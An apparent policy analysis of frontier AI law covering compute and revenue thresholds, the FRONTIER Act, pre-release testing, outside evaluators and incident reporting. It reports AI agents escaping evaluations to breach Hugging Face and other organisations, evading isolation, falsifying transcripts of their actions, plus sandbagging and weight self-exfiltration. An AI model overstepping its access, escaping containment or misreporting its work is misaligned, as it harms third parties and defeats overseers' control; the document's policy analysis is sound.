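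However, a rule about uses does little when there is no lawful user to regulate. Criminals who want malware will not comply with a requirement to file an impact assessment. Sometimes nobody has put the model to use yet. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models, one of them unreleased, had broken into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. Rules for hospitals or employers could not have applied, because none of them was using the agent.

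In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that the test should apply to the company. They think compute thresholds for individual models will keep going out of date, and that rules about uses burden the many businesses that adopt AI. They would regulate the few large companies that develop the most advanced models, for example those that spend at least a billion dollars a year on AI research and development. This would let a regulator deal with matters that don't belong to any single model, such as how a company protects its weights or what it does with unreleased models, and it would not cover start-ups. Ball has since joined OpenAI, according to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie report on which he advised, so he now appears to work for a company that his proposal would cover.

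Research spending is a better guide to danger than revenue, because a company can earn a great deal from advertising while training only modest models, and a laboratory with no products can train very powerful ones. But a trigger based only on the company would miss a small group that trained a dangerous model cheaply, or that removed the safeguards from a powerful one. Such a trigger also needs a definition of research spending that accountants can apply. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that two members of Congress introduced in July 2026, proposes one. The total includes spending on training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation, according to the bill's text (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). A developer just below a threshold could therefore cross it by hiring more safety testers, though the effect would be small in a budget of a billion dollars.

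The FRONTIER Act combines compute with company size, as the state laws do. Any company that trains a model above 10²⁶ FLOP would be a frontier developer. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes two higher tiers, based on revenue and spending over three years, including affiliates. A "large" developer has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The thresholds for a "very large" developer are $5 billion and $10 billion respectively. An earlier draft simply used $500 million in annual revenue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

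A developer that earns $100 million a year and has spent $2 billion on AI over three years would be large under the FRONTIER Act but not under the state laws. The reverse is true of a developer that earns $600 million a year and has spent $600 million on AI over three years. The federal bill's test seems better at identifying companies that do a lot of frontier research, but it still excludes a laboratory with no revenue, however much it spends.

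Another federal bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down their most powerful systems, but its test would leave some of those systems out. It would apply only if the computing for training cost over $100 million and the operator earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026). The bill would therefore not cover a new system, which has no earnings from the previous year, during its first months on the market, when its developer knows least about how it behaves when other people use it. The bill also covers only systems offered to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. These limits appear to exclude the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the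 sponsors introduced the bill. That breach began in a structured test of an unreleased model.

### A smaller model from a large developer

Suppose a company with $2 billion in annual revenue has released a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It then trains a second model from scratch with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Better training methods make the second model just as good as the first at finding software flaws, and it is cheaper to run.

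The second model is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, so the law presumes that it poses systemic risk, and the company has the full set of duties for it. If the company had used only 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, it would have had just the ordinary duties for general-purpose models, such as documentation, unless the Commission designated the model as posing systemic risk.

In California, the company is a large frontier developer because of its first model. But most of its duties concern frontier models, and the second model isn't one. The company does not have to publish a transparency report before releasing the second model or mention it in its safety framework. California also defines catastrophic risks and critical safety incidents in terms of frontier models, so the company would not have to report an accident that involved only the second model. The result is probably the same in New York and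 Illinois, whose definitions closely follow California's. The FRONTIER Act as introduced appears to have the same gap, because it defines catastrophic risk the same way.

Outside Europe and the United States, whether the law covers the company depends more on what it does with the model. China's rules would apply if the company offered the model to the public there. In South Korea, the model would be below the compute threshold, but duties could still apply if a hospital or bank used it for a high-impact purpose.

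The result could depend on how the company made the second model. If it had fine-tuned the first model, the compute from the original training would count and the new version would be a frontier model. Distillation, in which a developer trains a new, smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, is a more difficult case. The smaller model can inherit much of the larger one's ability, but it has its own weights and training run, and the state laws don't make clear whether the larger model's compute counts. New York's original bill covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million, but the state dropped that provision when it adopted California's definitions.

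The Institute for Law and AI, a research organisation, has proposed attaching reporting duties to the developer, whatever the size of the model. In the example, the company would have to report a serious accident with its second model because it is a frontier developer, and nobody would need to work out how much compute the model had used. This would probably add little work, because the company already needs staff and procedures to report incidents with its first model. It would also remove a reason to argue about distillation during an incident. The proposal would bring in more reports about minor models unless the law defined "serious" narrowly, and it would not cover a company that trained only small models. But it deals with the most worrying part of the gap, which is that a developer able to build frontier models can build a dangerous model below the threshold and have no duty to tell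 anyone when it goes wrong.

### Do the laws burden small firms or protect large ones?

Critics often say that AI safety laws will overwhelm small companies or protect big ones from competition. The argument is reasonable in general, since a company with 20 employees can't afford the compliance department that a company with 50,000 can. Whether it applies to this law depends on how small a company the thresholds can cover.

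If a rented chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, training a model with 10²⁶ operations would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million, before salaries, data or failed experiments. A company that can pay for this isn't a small business in the usual sense, even if it is young. If it earns less than $500 million a year, the state laws mainly require it to report critical incidents and publish a report on each new model, and writing that report costs little compared with training the model.

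The entrenchment argument is also weak against the state laws, because they put their heaviest duties on the largest developers. An established company has to publish and follow a safety framework while a new competitor with less revenue does not, which if anything favours the newcomer. Crossing the $500 million revenue threshold does add costs, but even if the extra duties cost $5 million a year, an invented figure that is probably too high, that would be 1% of revenue for a company that had just crossed it.

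The objection is stronger against the EU's threshold. On the same assumptions, training a model with 10²⁵ operations costs about $14 million, which many start-ups could raise, and the AI Act has no revenue test to exempt them from the systemic-risk duties. A start-up has some protection because it can try to persuade the Commission that its model is not among the most advanced, but making the case takes time and legal help.

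The American thresholds could also reach smaller companies as computing gets cheaper. If the price of each operation fell by 80%, the $140 million training run would cost $28 million. Crowell & Moring cite projections of about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Those projections are for models, and a few large developers may account for most of them. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that lawmakers anticipated this problem by requiring the yearly review of the definitions. Under a threshold in dollars, like the one in New York's original bill, cheaper computing would instead let a company train ever larger models without being covered.

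The FRONTIER Act would let a new federal official raise its compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but Trahan's summary does not mention any power to lower them. Raising them would protect small developers if computing became cheaper. If cheaper models became more dangerous, the thresholds would have to be lowered to cover their developers.

Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, says that inconsistent state rules burden small firms most and could lead some services to leave certain states (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). This may well be true of AI and internet laws in general, but his example was a conflict between laws that require websites to check users' ages and laws that limit the personal data they can keep. The frontier laws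 do not apply to most small companies, and the three states use nearly the same definitions.

CCIA has also estimated that overriding state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Nearly all of that is extra tax revenue that its economist expects from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the figure rests on the group's own assumptions. The figure also covers state AI laws of every kind, so it is very weak evidence of what regulating frontier developers would cost.

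### What the developers want

The large developers disagree about regulation, and some have changed their positions. In August 2025, OpenAI asked Governor Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they had signed the EU's code of practice or agreed to work with the federal government on testing. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 the next month, though it said it would prefer a federal law. Both companies signed the European code, which sets out how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

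Reuters reported that OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules in September 2026, two months after it disclosed the Hugging Face breach. A company's support for binding rules is harder to dismiss than its support for voluntary ones, because binding rules can cost it money. But a national law could also replace the state laws that already apply to OpenAI, so how much the company is accepting depends on the federal duties and on whether stricter state laws remain in force.

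Political spending gives some further evidence that people at the top of the industry expect these laws to matter. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz are among the main backers of Leading the Future, a political fund that campaigned against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Anthropic has given $20 million to a group that supports AI regulation. Brockman gave his own money, so his donations don't necessarily reflect OpenAI's policy.

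CCIA wants a single national standard. CCIA's Schruers said at a panel on 1 December that a harmonised approach is what matters and that overriding state laws is not a goal in itself. The group had earlier asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law, but the governor signed it.

### Congress and the states

As of early December 2026, Congress has not passed a law that puts safety duties on frontier developers or overrides state AI laws. The Trump administration has sought such an override, known as pre-emption, for more than a year. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White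 House asked Congress for a uniform national framework, arguing that "a patchwork of conflicting state laws would undermine American innovation", as FedScoop's *White House gives Congress its AI policy wishlist in new legislative framework* reports.

The administration has had more success with individual states. A Utah bill with the same compute and revenue thresholds as California's law passed a House committee without opposition in early 2026. It died in the state Senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" and considered the bill unfixable, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill's Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, plans to bring it back. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued over Colorado's 2024 law, and the state rewrote it before any court ruled.

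The most developed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, sponsored by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. As introduced, it would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's summary cites statutes in California, New York and Illinois as examples of laws that impose such obligations. States could still regulate deployers and users. This is close to the White House's preference for leaving model development to the federal government, but the bill would impose much heavier duties on developers than the White House had suggested.

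The November elections changed the bill's prospects by giving Democrats majorities in both chambers from January. According to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Trahan is reworking the bill so that it would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. The new version would also require disclosures and audits about the use of AI to build new AI models. Ted Lieu, who will be the fourth-ranking Democrat in the House, is drafting a separate bill that would also leave stricter state laws in place. Either bill would need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto.

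It may be hard to decide which law is stricter when they cover different companies. Illinois requires audits for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The FRONTIER Act would require them for developers with more than $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending. Of the two developers compared earlier, the one that earns $600 million and spends modestly on AI would need an audit only under Illinois law. The other, which earns $100 million and spends heavily on AI, would need one only under the federal bill. If a court had to pick the more protective law as a whole, one of these developers could end up with no audit. Trahan has not yet published the new text, so it isn't clear whether judges would compare the laws as a whole or separately for each developer.

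## Should developers have to test models before release, and who should run the tests?

A developer has complete control of a model until release, so the weeks before release are the best time to find a danger. For an open-weight model, they are also the last chance to act on it. This is a strong argument for legally requiring developers to test. But the requirement achieves little if the tests are poor or the developer can ignore the results, and a model can also do harm before it is released.

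### How a test works

To test whether a new model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, testers first describe how the harm would come about, including who the attacker is, what they already know and which steps they would need help with. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires this kind of description for four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, large-scale cyberattacks, manipulation of large numbers of people, and humans losing control of a model.

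The testers also need a threshold, preferably one they set before seeing any results. Many large developers have published their own thresholds. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that itself tests models, quotes OpenAI's "High" level for biology. A model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating known threats than the tools available in 2021 did.

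Testers then choose the tasks. A set of expert-written questions is easy to run but mostly measures the model's knowledge. A practical task, such as breaking into a practice computer network, shows more of what it can do. In an uplift study, people attempt part of the attacker's work with and without the model. To take invented figures, if 4 of 40 novices wrote a workable plan using only a search engine and 12 of 40 did so with the model, the model would have tripled the success rate. Such studies come closest to measuring the real danger, but they are slow because they need human participants.

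Testers then try to get the model's best performance, which they call elicitation. A released model refuses many dangerous requests, but a determined attacker may bypass those refusals or remove them by fine-tuning. So testers use a version with few safeguards, give it tools and extra computing time, and sometimes fine-tune it for the task. The Code, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires them to at least match what the relevant attackers could achieve and to guard against sandbagging, in which a model does worse on a test on purpose.

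Finally, the testers switch the safeguards back on and try to defeat them. The developer compares the results with its threshold, leaving a margin for whatever the tests missed. It can then release the model, add safeguards and test again, or withhold it.

### What a pass shows

A pass shows that these testers, with this much time and these tools, could not get the model to do these tasks. How much comfort that gives depends partly on the number of attempts. Suppose a model fails at an attack 100 times in a row. If its true success rate were p, the chance of that would be:

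(1 − p)¹⁰⁰

With p at 3%, the result is about 5%, so a model that succeeds 3% of the time would pass this test about once in 20 tries. An attacker who then made 100 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To rule out a success rate of 0.1% with the same confidence, the testers would need about 3,000 failed attempts. That is easy with short questions but very expensive with tasks that take a day.

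Customers also keep changing the model after the test by fine-tuning it and connecting it to new tools, so a pass in March is weaker evidence in September that the model is safe.

Failing a safety test is usually more informative than passing one. A model that has broken into a realistic practice network even once is capable of doing so, whereas a model that hasn't may only have lacked the right prompt. Fails can also mislead, because practice networks are often less well defended than real ones, and a good score on virology questions doesn't mean that a novice could follow the answers in a laboratory. Testing is still useful, but a law should treat a pass as evidence only for a limited time and require new tests when the model or its safeguards change substantially.

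### Testing, publishing and withholding

A law can require a developer to test a model, to publish what it tested, or to withhold a model that does badly. These requirements place very different demands on the developer, though newspapers tend to call them all "safety testing laws".

| Law | Must the developer test? | Who sees the results? | Must it withhold a dangerous model? |
|---|---|---|---|
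| EU AI Act, for developers that follow the Code | Yes | The EU's AI Office | Yes, by criteria the developer sets |
| California SB 53 | Only as its own framework provides | The public, in summary | No |
| New York RAISE Act, as signed in December 2025 | Yes | The public could read the safety protocol | Yes, if the risk is "unreasonable" |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | Only as its own framework provides | The public, in summary | No |

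Article 55 of the AI Act contains the clearest duty to test. Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, including by deliberately attacking them, and must assess and reduce the risks they find. The article gives little detail, so the Code matters a great deal in practice. The European Commission says developers can rely on the Code's safety chapter to comply, but under the Code's own terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

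A developer that follows the Code completes a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market and sends the AI Office a report. The report contains all the relevant test results and, for each relevant test, at least five randomly chosen samples of what the model was asked and how it answered. Requiring samples is sensible because an official can use them to spot a test that was too easy or a model that kept refusing to take part. The developer may go ahead only if the risks are acceptable, but it writes the criteria for acceptable risk itself. A cautious company and a reckless one could therefore test identical models and reach opposite decisions, though the reckless company would at least have to justify its criteria to the AI Office.

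SB 53 does not require developers to run any specific test. A large frontier developer must publish and follow a framework that describes how it sets danger thresholds and checks models against them. When the developer releases a frontier model, it must also summarise its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. This creates an indirect duty to test, because the developer must run any test its framework promises, though it can limit that duty by promising little. Frontier developers with revenue below $500 million have lighter duties. Their release reports must cover matters such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, but can leave out whether anyone checked the model for knowledge of weapons.

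New York's RAISE Act, as signed in December 2025, went further. It required a large developer to test each frontier model before deployment for an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The developer could not deploy a model that posed such a risk. Before the Act took effect, the legislature removed this ban, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains, and replaced the Act's safety protocols with California's frameworks and reports.

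The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) still imposes a duty to explain. A large developer's framework must describe "in detail" how the developer reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model, and the developer must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a developer found that its model could guide an amateur through most of the steps to a weapon, and its framework permitted the release of such models with a simple filter, it could apparently publish both facts and release the model.

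A ban on release has drawbacks. The original Act did not say how much risk was unreasonable, so developers would have had to guess what a court might later decide, with up to $10 million at stake for a first violation. A developer worried about the results might also choose gentler tests. Still, courts routinely apply standards of reasonableness to doctors and car makers, and a regulator can require tests hard enough to be informative. The vagueness was a reason to define the standard better. Removing the ban instead left New York with no rule against releasing a model that its own developer had found to be dangerous.

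In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers of the largest models to share the results of their safety tests with the US federal government. The order did not forbid them to release a model that did badly. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### The developer as its own examiner

The obvious objection to all these laws is that developers judge the safety of their own models. A developer that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model loses money every week it delays release, and its testers work for the people who want to release it. Even if nobody cheats, this pressure can affect the results, because testers can stop looking for better prompts a week early or treat a borderline result as a pass.

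The usual reply is that only the developer has the access and the skill. It can examine the model's internal calculations, compare versions from different stages of training and see the training data. It can also test continuously, which nobody outside can do with a model they have not yet received. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer and colleagues defend SB 53 partly on these grounds: companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the law trusts them to design their own precautions while officials check their claims. (One of the authors, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has since joined Anthropic.)

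I think that reply is right about who should run the first tests but wrong about who should make the final judgment. Developers can give others access, and a law can require them to. Skill is scarcer, but evaluators outside the companies also have it.

Companies' voluntary commitments also vary. METR compared the safety policies that 12 companies had published by December 2025. Nine said when or how often they would test their models and nine gave conditions for stopping a release, but only seven committed to bringing out a model's full capabilities in tests. A company without that last commitment can keep all its other promises and still judge a dangerous model safe. The count doesn't measure whether companies follow their policies.

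### Hired evaluators

An outside firm or non-profit has less reason than the developer to want the model released. It may also have tested several companies' models and so know what a suspicious result looks like. But a developer that chooses and pays its evaluator can hire a friendlier one next time, just as companies can with their financial auditors.

Another weakness is that outside evaluators often get less access to a model than the developer's own staff, which makes their tests less thorough. For example, if they can use only the version that customers will get, they may learn that it refuses to discuss weapons but not what information about them it could produce without that safeguard.

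The Code addresses several of these problems. Evaluators must not depend on the developer financially or for their management or operations. A single contract presumably doesn't amount to dependence, but an evaluator that earned most of its income from one developer would have trouble qualifying. The developer must give evaluators adequate access, including to the model version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate, and enough time, for which the Code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests. After release, the developer must give some independent evaluators free access and normally cannot delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days.

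A developer can skip outside testing if the model is no more dangerous than one already shown to be safe, or if the developer looks for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. In the second case, the developer must account for the extra uncertainty but can still release the model. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) also notes these two exceptions in its comparison of eight developers.

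That makes the number of qualified evaluators important. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter said they had assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, in a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's text. Suppose 10 companies each release three models a year, and three people spend 20 days testing each model for each of the four dangers. That comes to 7,200 working days, or about 33 people working full time. Finding them should be possible, though few specialists understand both language models and, say, virology. The drafters also warned that hundreds of models might soon exceed the EU's compute threshold. Testing 200 of them in a year at the same rate would take about 220 people. The exception for models no more dangerous than a safe one would reduce this number, perhaps by a lot.

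### Government institutes

A government institute does not need the developer's money, and its staff can use classified weapons information that no company should hold. The best-known such institutes are the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department.

AISI shows that a government can hire skilled staff. The drafters of the EU's safety chapter wrote that AISI had recruited from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by approaching candidates directly, speeding up its hiring and paying much more than the civil service normally does. They wanted the EU's AI Office to recruit the same way and expand its safety unit to 100 staff. An office without skilled staff would have trouble judging the reports developers send it.

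The institutes' main difficulty is getting access to models. AISI has no regulation to enforce, and both institutes test unreleased models with developers' agreement. A developer that expected an embarrassing result could decline, or hand over the model too late for the findings to affect the release. An institute that depends on a company's goodwill may also hesitate to criticise it. Governments also have interests as buyers of AI, and many want their national companies to win, which could make an institute stricter with foreign models than domestic ones.

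For the most serious dangers, I would choose a government institute over a hired evaluator, if the institute had a legal right to access the models. Testing whether a model could help someone build weapons requires some information that is unsafe to share with a hired evaluator, and a company can replace an evaluator it hires.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed to embedding third-party evaluators in the company. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment, the news agency ANI reported.

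An embedded evaluator works inside the company for months or years, while a visiting evaluator sees a finished model for a few weeks. The embedded evaluator can therefore examine a model while it is still in training, investigate an odd result with the engineers who produced it, and notice when a team drops a test because the launch is close.

Embedded evaluators may come to think like the company. They work beside its staff, may hope for a job there and need its computers for everything they do. They probably would not count as independent under the Code, which rules out operational dependence. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a similar problem with the inspectors it keeps at power plants, so it moves them to other sites after some years. But those inspectors work for the regulator, while embedded evaluators are in a weaker position because they depend on the company's goodwill.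 Anthropic and OpenAI made their pledges voluntarily, so either could end the arrangement if it became inconvenient.

Embedded evaluators will probably be more useful if they can report concerns directly to a regulator, because they could then tell it much that it cannot see for itself. If they need the company's permission to report, their role is closer to that of consultants.

A legislature could combine these testers without having all four repeat the same work. The developer would test throughout training and bear the legal duty. For the most serious dangers, an outside tester not chosen by the developer would then repeat the most important tests and look for gaps. A levy on developers could pay for this, so that no evaluator depended on a particular customer. New York already has the beginnings of such a system, because it will charge large frontier developers a fee towards the regulator's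 costs, according to Cooley.

### Models at work before their release

Most testing duties apply at release, so they miss problems during internal deployment. A developer might finish training a model in January, let it write code and run experiments for four months, and release it in May. During those months, the model might have access to the company's systems, including the ones that store its weights.

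The state laws partly address this. In both California and New York, a large developer's framework must cover the risks of internal use, and the developer must send the regulator a summary of its assessments of those risks, normally every three months. The National Law Review reports that New York's regulator wants each summary within 30 days of the end of the quarter. A developer that began using a model on 2 January could therefore wait almost four months, until 30 April, to tell the regulator. The summaries help officials follow what is happening, but they arrive too late for officials to act on a particular model. Developers below the revenue threshold don't have to send them.

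The Code is better on this point because developers that sign it agree to run lighter tests throughout a model's life, for instance whenever training compute reaches a certain level, and to continue developing or using the model only if the risks are acceptable. The full assessment is still due only before the model goes on the market. OpenAI's framework similarly requires adequate safeguards before deployment for a model at its "High" level, but during development for one at the more dangerous "Critical" level, whatever the plans for release.

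Developers can fairly object that they cannot run a month of tests on every version of a model, because training produces many versions and most will never be used. Requiring tests before any internal use would also be unworkable, because testing a model means running it. The timing should instead depend on what the developer lets the model do. Asking a new model questions on an isolated computer is fairly safe, so the full tests can wait until just before the developer lets it change the company's code, use the internet or work for long periods without supervision. New York's law partly does this by requiring frameworks to cover the decision to use a model "extensively internally", but each company decides what counts as extensive.

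### When a test does the damage

Testing a model for dangerous abilities means giving it a chance to use them. In a cybersecurity test, for example, an evaluator builds a practice network and tells the model to break into it. If a mistake in the set-up leaves the network connected to the internet, the model may attack a real company's server as though it were part of the exercise.

In 2026, models being tested by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and AISI reached systems outside their tests. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. AISI is a government institute with a good reputation, so careless companies are not the whole problem.

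Good testing practice makes these accidents more dangerous. The Code favours testing a version with few safeguards and whatever tools a serious attacker would have, because a weaker test might miss something, but that version is also the most dangerous one to lose control of. A legislature that requires realistic tests should therefore also require strong containment, such as a network with no physical connection to the outside and a person who watches the test and can stop it.

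It is harder to say who has the duty when an outside evaluator sets up the test wrongly. New York's law covers only those who train frontier models, so an evaluator that only tests them has no duties under it. Giving a model to an evaluator doesn't count as deploying it, so the developer's release duties have not yet begun. That rule makes sense, because a developer shouldn't have to publish a report on a finished model before anyone outside has checked it. The developer must still follow its own framework, but the framework may not cover how evaluators contain a model.

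The Code leaves much the same gap. It requires evaluators to have proper information security, and the developer to consider the risks to the model's security when it gives them deeper access. These requirements mainly protect the model from theft, but the organisations in the 2026 cases needed protection from the model itself. The developer is arguably responsible anyway, because it has agreed to continue development only while the risk of losing control is acceptable. This reading seems reasonable, but it would make the developer answer for a network that it did not build and may never have seen.

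To protect the evaluator's independence, the Code forbids developers from storing or analysing the evaluator's exchanges with the model without the evaluator's permission. A developer that follows this rule might not notice its model attacking a third party's server during a test, even when the model runs on the developer's own computers.

The owner of a damaged server could still sue the evaluator or the developer for negligence, but it would be better to decide in advance who is responsible for each task. Whoever runs the test environment should have to contain the model, because they control the network. The developer should have to check the containment before handing over a version of the model with its safeguards removed. The evaluator should have to allow an automatic alarm that detects outside connections without recording the test. A government institute would need equivalent rules,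 since a law about developers would not cover it.

Stricter duties could drive away small evaluators, who may not be able to afford the equipment or insurance, and qualified evaluators are already scarce. The developer could instead provide a secure environment for the evaluator to run its tests in. This would make the evaluator more dependent on the company it was testing, but I think the protection for outsiders would justify that in a cyber test of a model without safeguards.

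## Do reporting duties on developers bring AI incidents to light?

Incident reporting laws are meant to ensure that an authority learns about dangerous events even when the company involved would prefer to keep quiet. AI developers disclosed many such events in 2026. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents*, an executive of the security firm Mitiga counts roughly 30 accounts of AI agents taking unauthorised actions during training or testing, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta released between July and October. But in the best-known cases, it is hard to find a law that clearly required disclosure.

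### What developers must report, and when

The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". The Code of Practice sets reporting deadlines, in days, for the developers that sign it. In California and New York, frontier developers must report critical safety incidents.

| Law | What counts | Who receives the report | Deadline | In force? |
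|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the Code | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; infringement of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment. The Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | AI Office | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for the rest | Yes, but the Code is voluntary |
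| California SB 53 | Four kinds of critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Much the same as in California | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |

California also gives developers 24 hours to alert an authority, such as the police, if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. All the deadlines in the table start when the developer learns of the incident, which may be long after it happened.

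### A European definition written for products

Under the AI Act, an incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of the harms in the table. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, an October 2026 article by Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch republished by the Institute for Law and AI, explains that lawmakers wrote this definition for AI systems with a specific purpose. They reused it without adapting it when they added the rules on general-purpose models after ChatGPT came out.

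The definition fits the earlier hospital example, in which the assistant recommends ten times the right dose and a patient becomes seriously ill. A person is injured, and an identifiable product contributed to the injury. With a model, the first sign of danger is often a different kind of event, such as a thief copying the weights or the model breaking out of a test and attacking another company's computers. Neither event has to injure anyone or damage a physical object, and "property" in the definition appears to mean physical objects, at least for AI systems.

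The European Commission has tried to fill this gap. Its guidelines treat serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model or its physical infrastructure as serious incidents. They mention cyberattacks and the "(self-)exfiltration" of a model's weights, which means that someone, or the model itself, copies the weights out of a secure environment. The Code uses similar wording. Neither document binds a court, but only the Commission enforces these rules, so developers have good reason to follow its interpretation.

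A developer could resist reporting by arguing that lawmakers listed four kinds of harm and left out computer break-ins. LawAI replies that the EU's Court of Justice considers a provision's purpose and context as well as its wording, and that this one is meant to tell the AI Office about dangers it can't see for itself. LawAI's argument seems stronger, though it is easier to make against a company that signed the Code, as OpenAI did, than against Meta, which refused to. It also covers only cybersecurity. If a test showed that a model could guide an amateur through making a pathogen, the developer would have to include the result in its risk assessment, but it is unclear whether the developer would also have to report it as an incident.

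### Why most of California's categories require an injury

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- access to a frontier model's weights without permission, or tampering with or theft of the weights, that results in death or bodily injury
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage
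- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk"

Only the deception category can apply before anyone is harmed. Injuries are easy to verify and a rule based on them produces few reports, which presumably appealed to legislators a year after the governor had vetoed a stricter bill. But the rule delays reports until they are of little use. If a foreign government steals a model's weights and nobody gets hurt, the developer doesn't have to report it. If someone uses the stolen copy to poison a water supply two years later, the theft becomes reportable, but by then the state can no longer stop the thief.

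Under the deception category, a developer has to judge whether its model's behaviour makes a catastrophe materially more likely, and LawAI doubts that any developer could judge this with confidence. A developer that would rather not report can usually find a reason to conclude that it doesn't. The category also excludes deception during tests designed to bring it out.

When a developer does report, California receives little information. The report must give the date, the reason the event qualifies, whether it involved internal use and a "short and plain" description. The developer doesn't have to send anything further, even if its first account turns out to be wrong. By contrast, the Code requires a developer to update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and then to send a final report.

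### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, during an internal OpenAI evaluation of how well its models could hack, some agents got out of the test environment, reached the internet and broke into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents in the evaluation joined the attack. They got around measures meant to isolate them from one another, and some falsified the transcripts of their actions.

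According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the attack took place from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out, and it told the public the next day. OpenAI also told the AI Office.

European law probably required that report, although no court has ruled on this. The Commission's examples of a serious breach include a model that copies its own weights, so the model can be the attacker as well as the target. The Code counts hacking by a model among the risks that developers must address, and its reporting duty applies even if the model contributed to the breach only indirectly. The number of agents and the controls they defeated make it hard to call the breach minor. If OpenAI's five-day reporting period began on 20 July, its first report was due on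 25 July.

It is less certain that the Act covered the models. It applies to models on the EU market and generally excludes testing and development before a model reaches that market. Most of the damage came from an internal model that OpenAI said it did not intend to release. But agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI released Sol on 9 July, after the incident began but before the agents got into Hugging Face. LawAI argues that Sol's involvement brought the whole incident under the Act, and that OpenAI then had to report on the internal model too, because a report that omitted the main attacker would hardly contain the "relevant information" the Act requires.

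On this reading, OpenAI had a duty to report because it happened to include a released model in the test. If it had used only the internal model, Hugging Face could have suffered the same breach and OpenAI could have argued that it had no duty to report it. Some lawyers think that a model intended for the EU market must comply from the start of its development, and that only enforcement must wait until launch. Their view would extend the duty to models awaiting release, but not to those a developer plans to keep for itself. LawAI would extend reporting to purely internal models that have a substantial and foreseeable effect in the EU, but admits that the Act may not support this.

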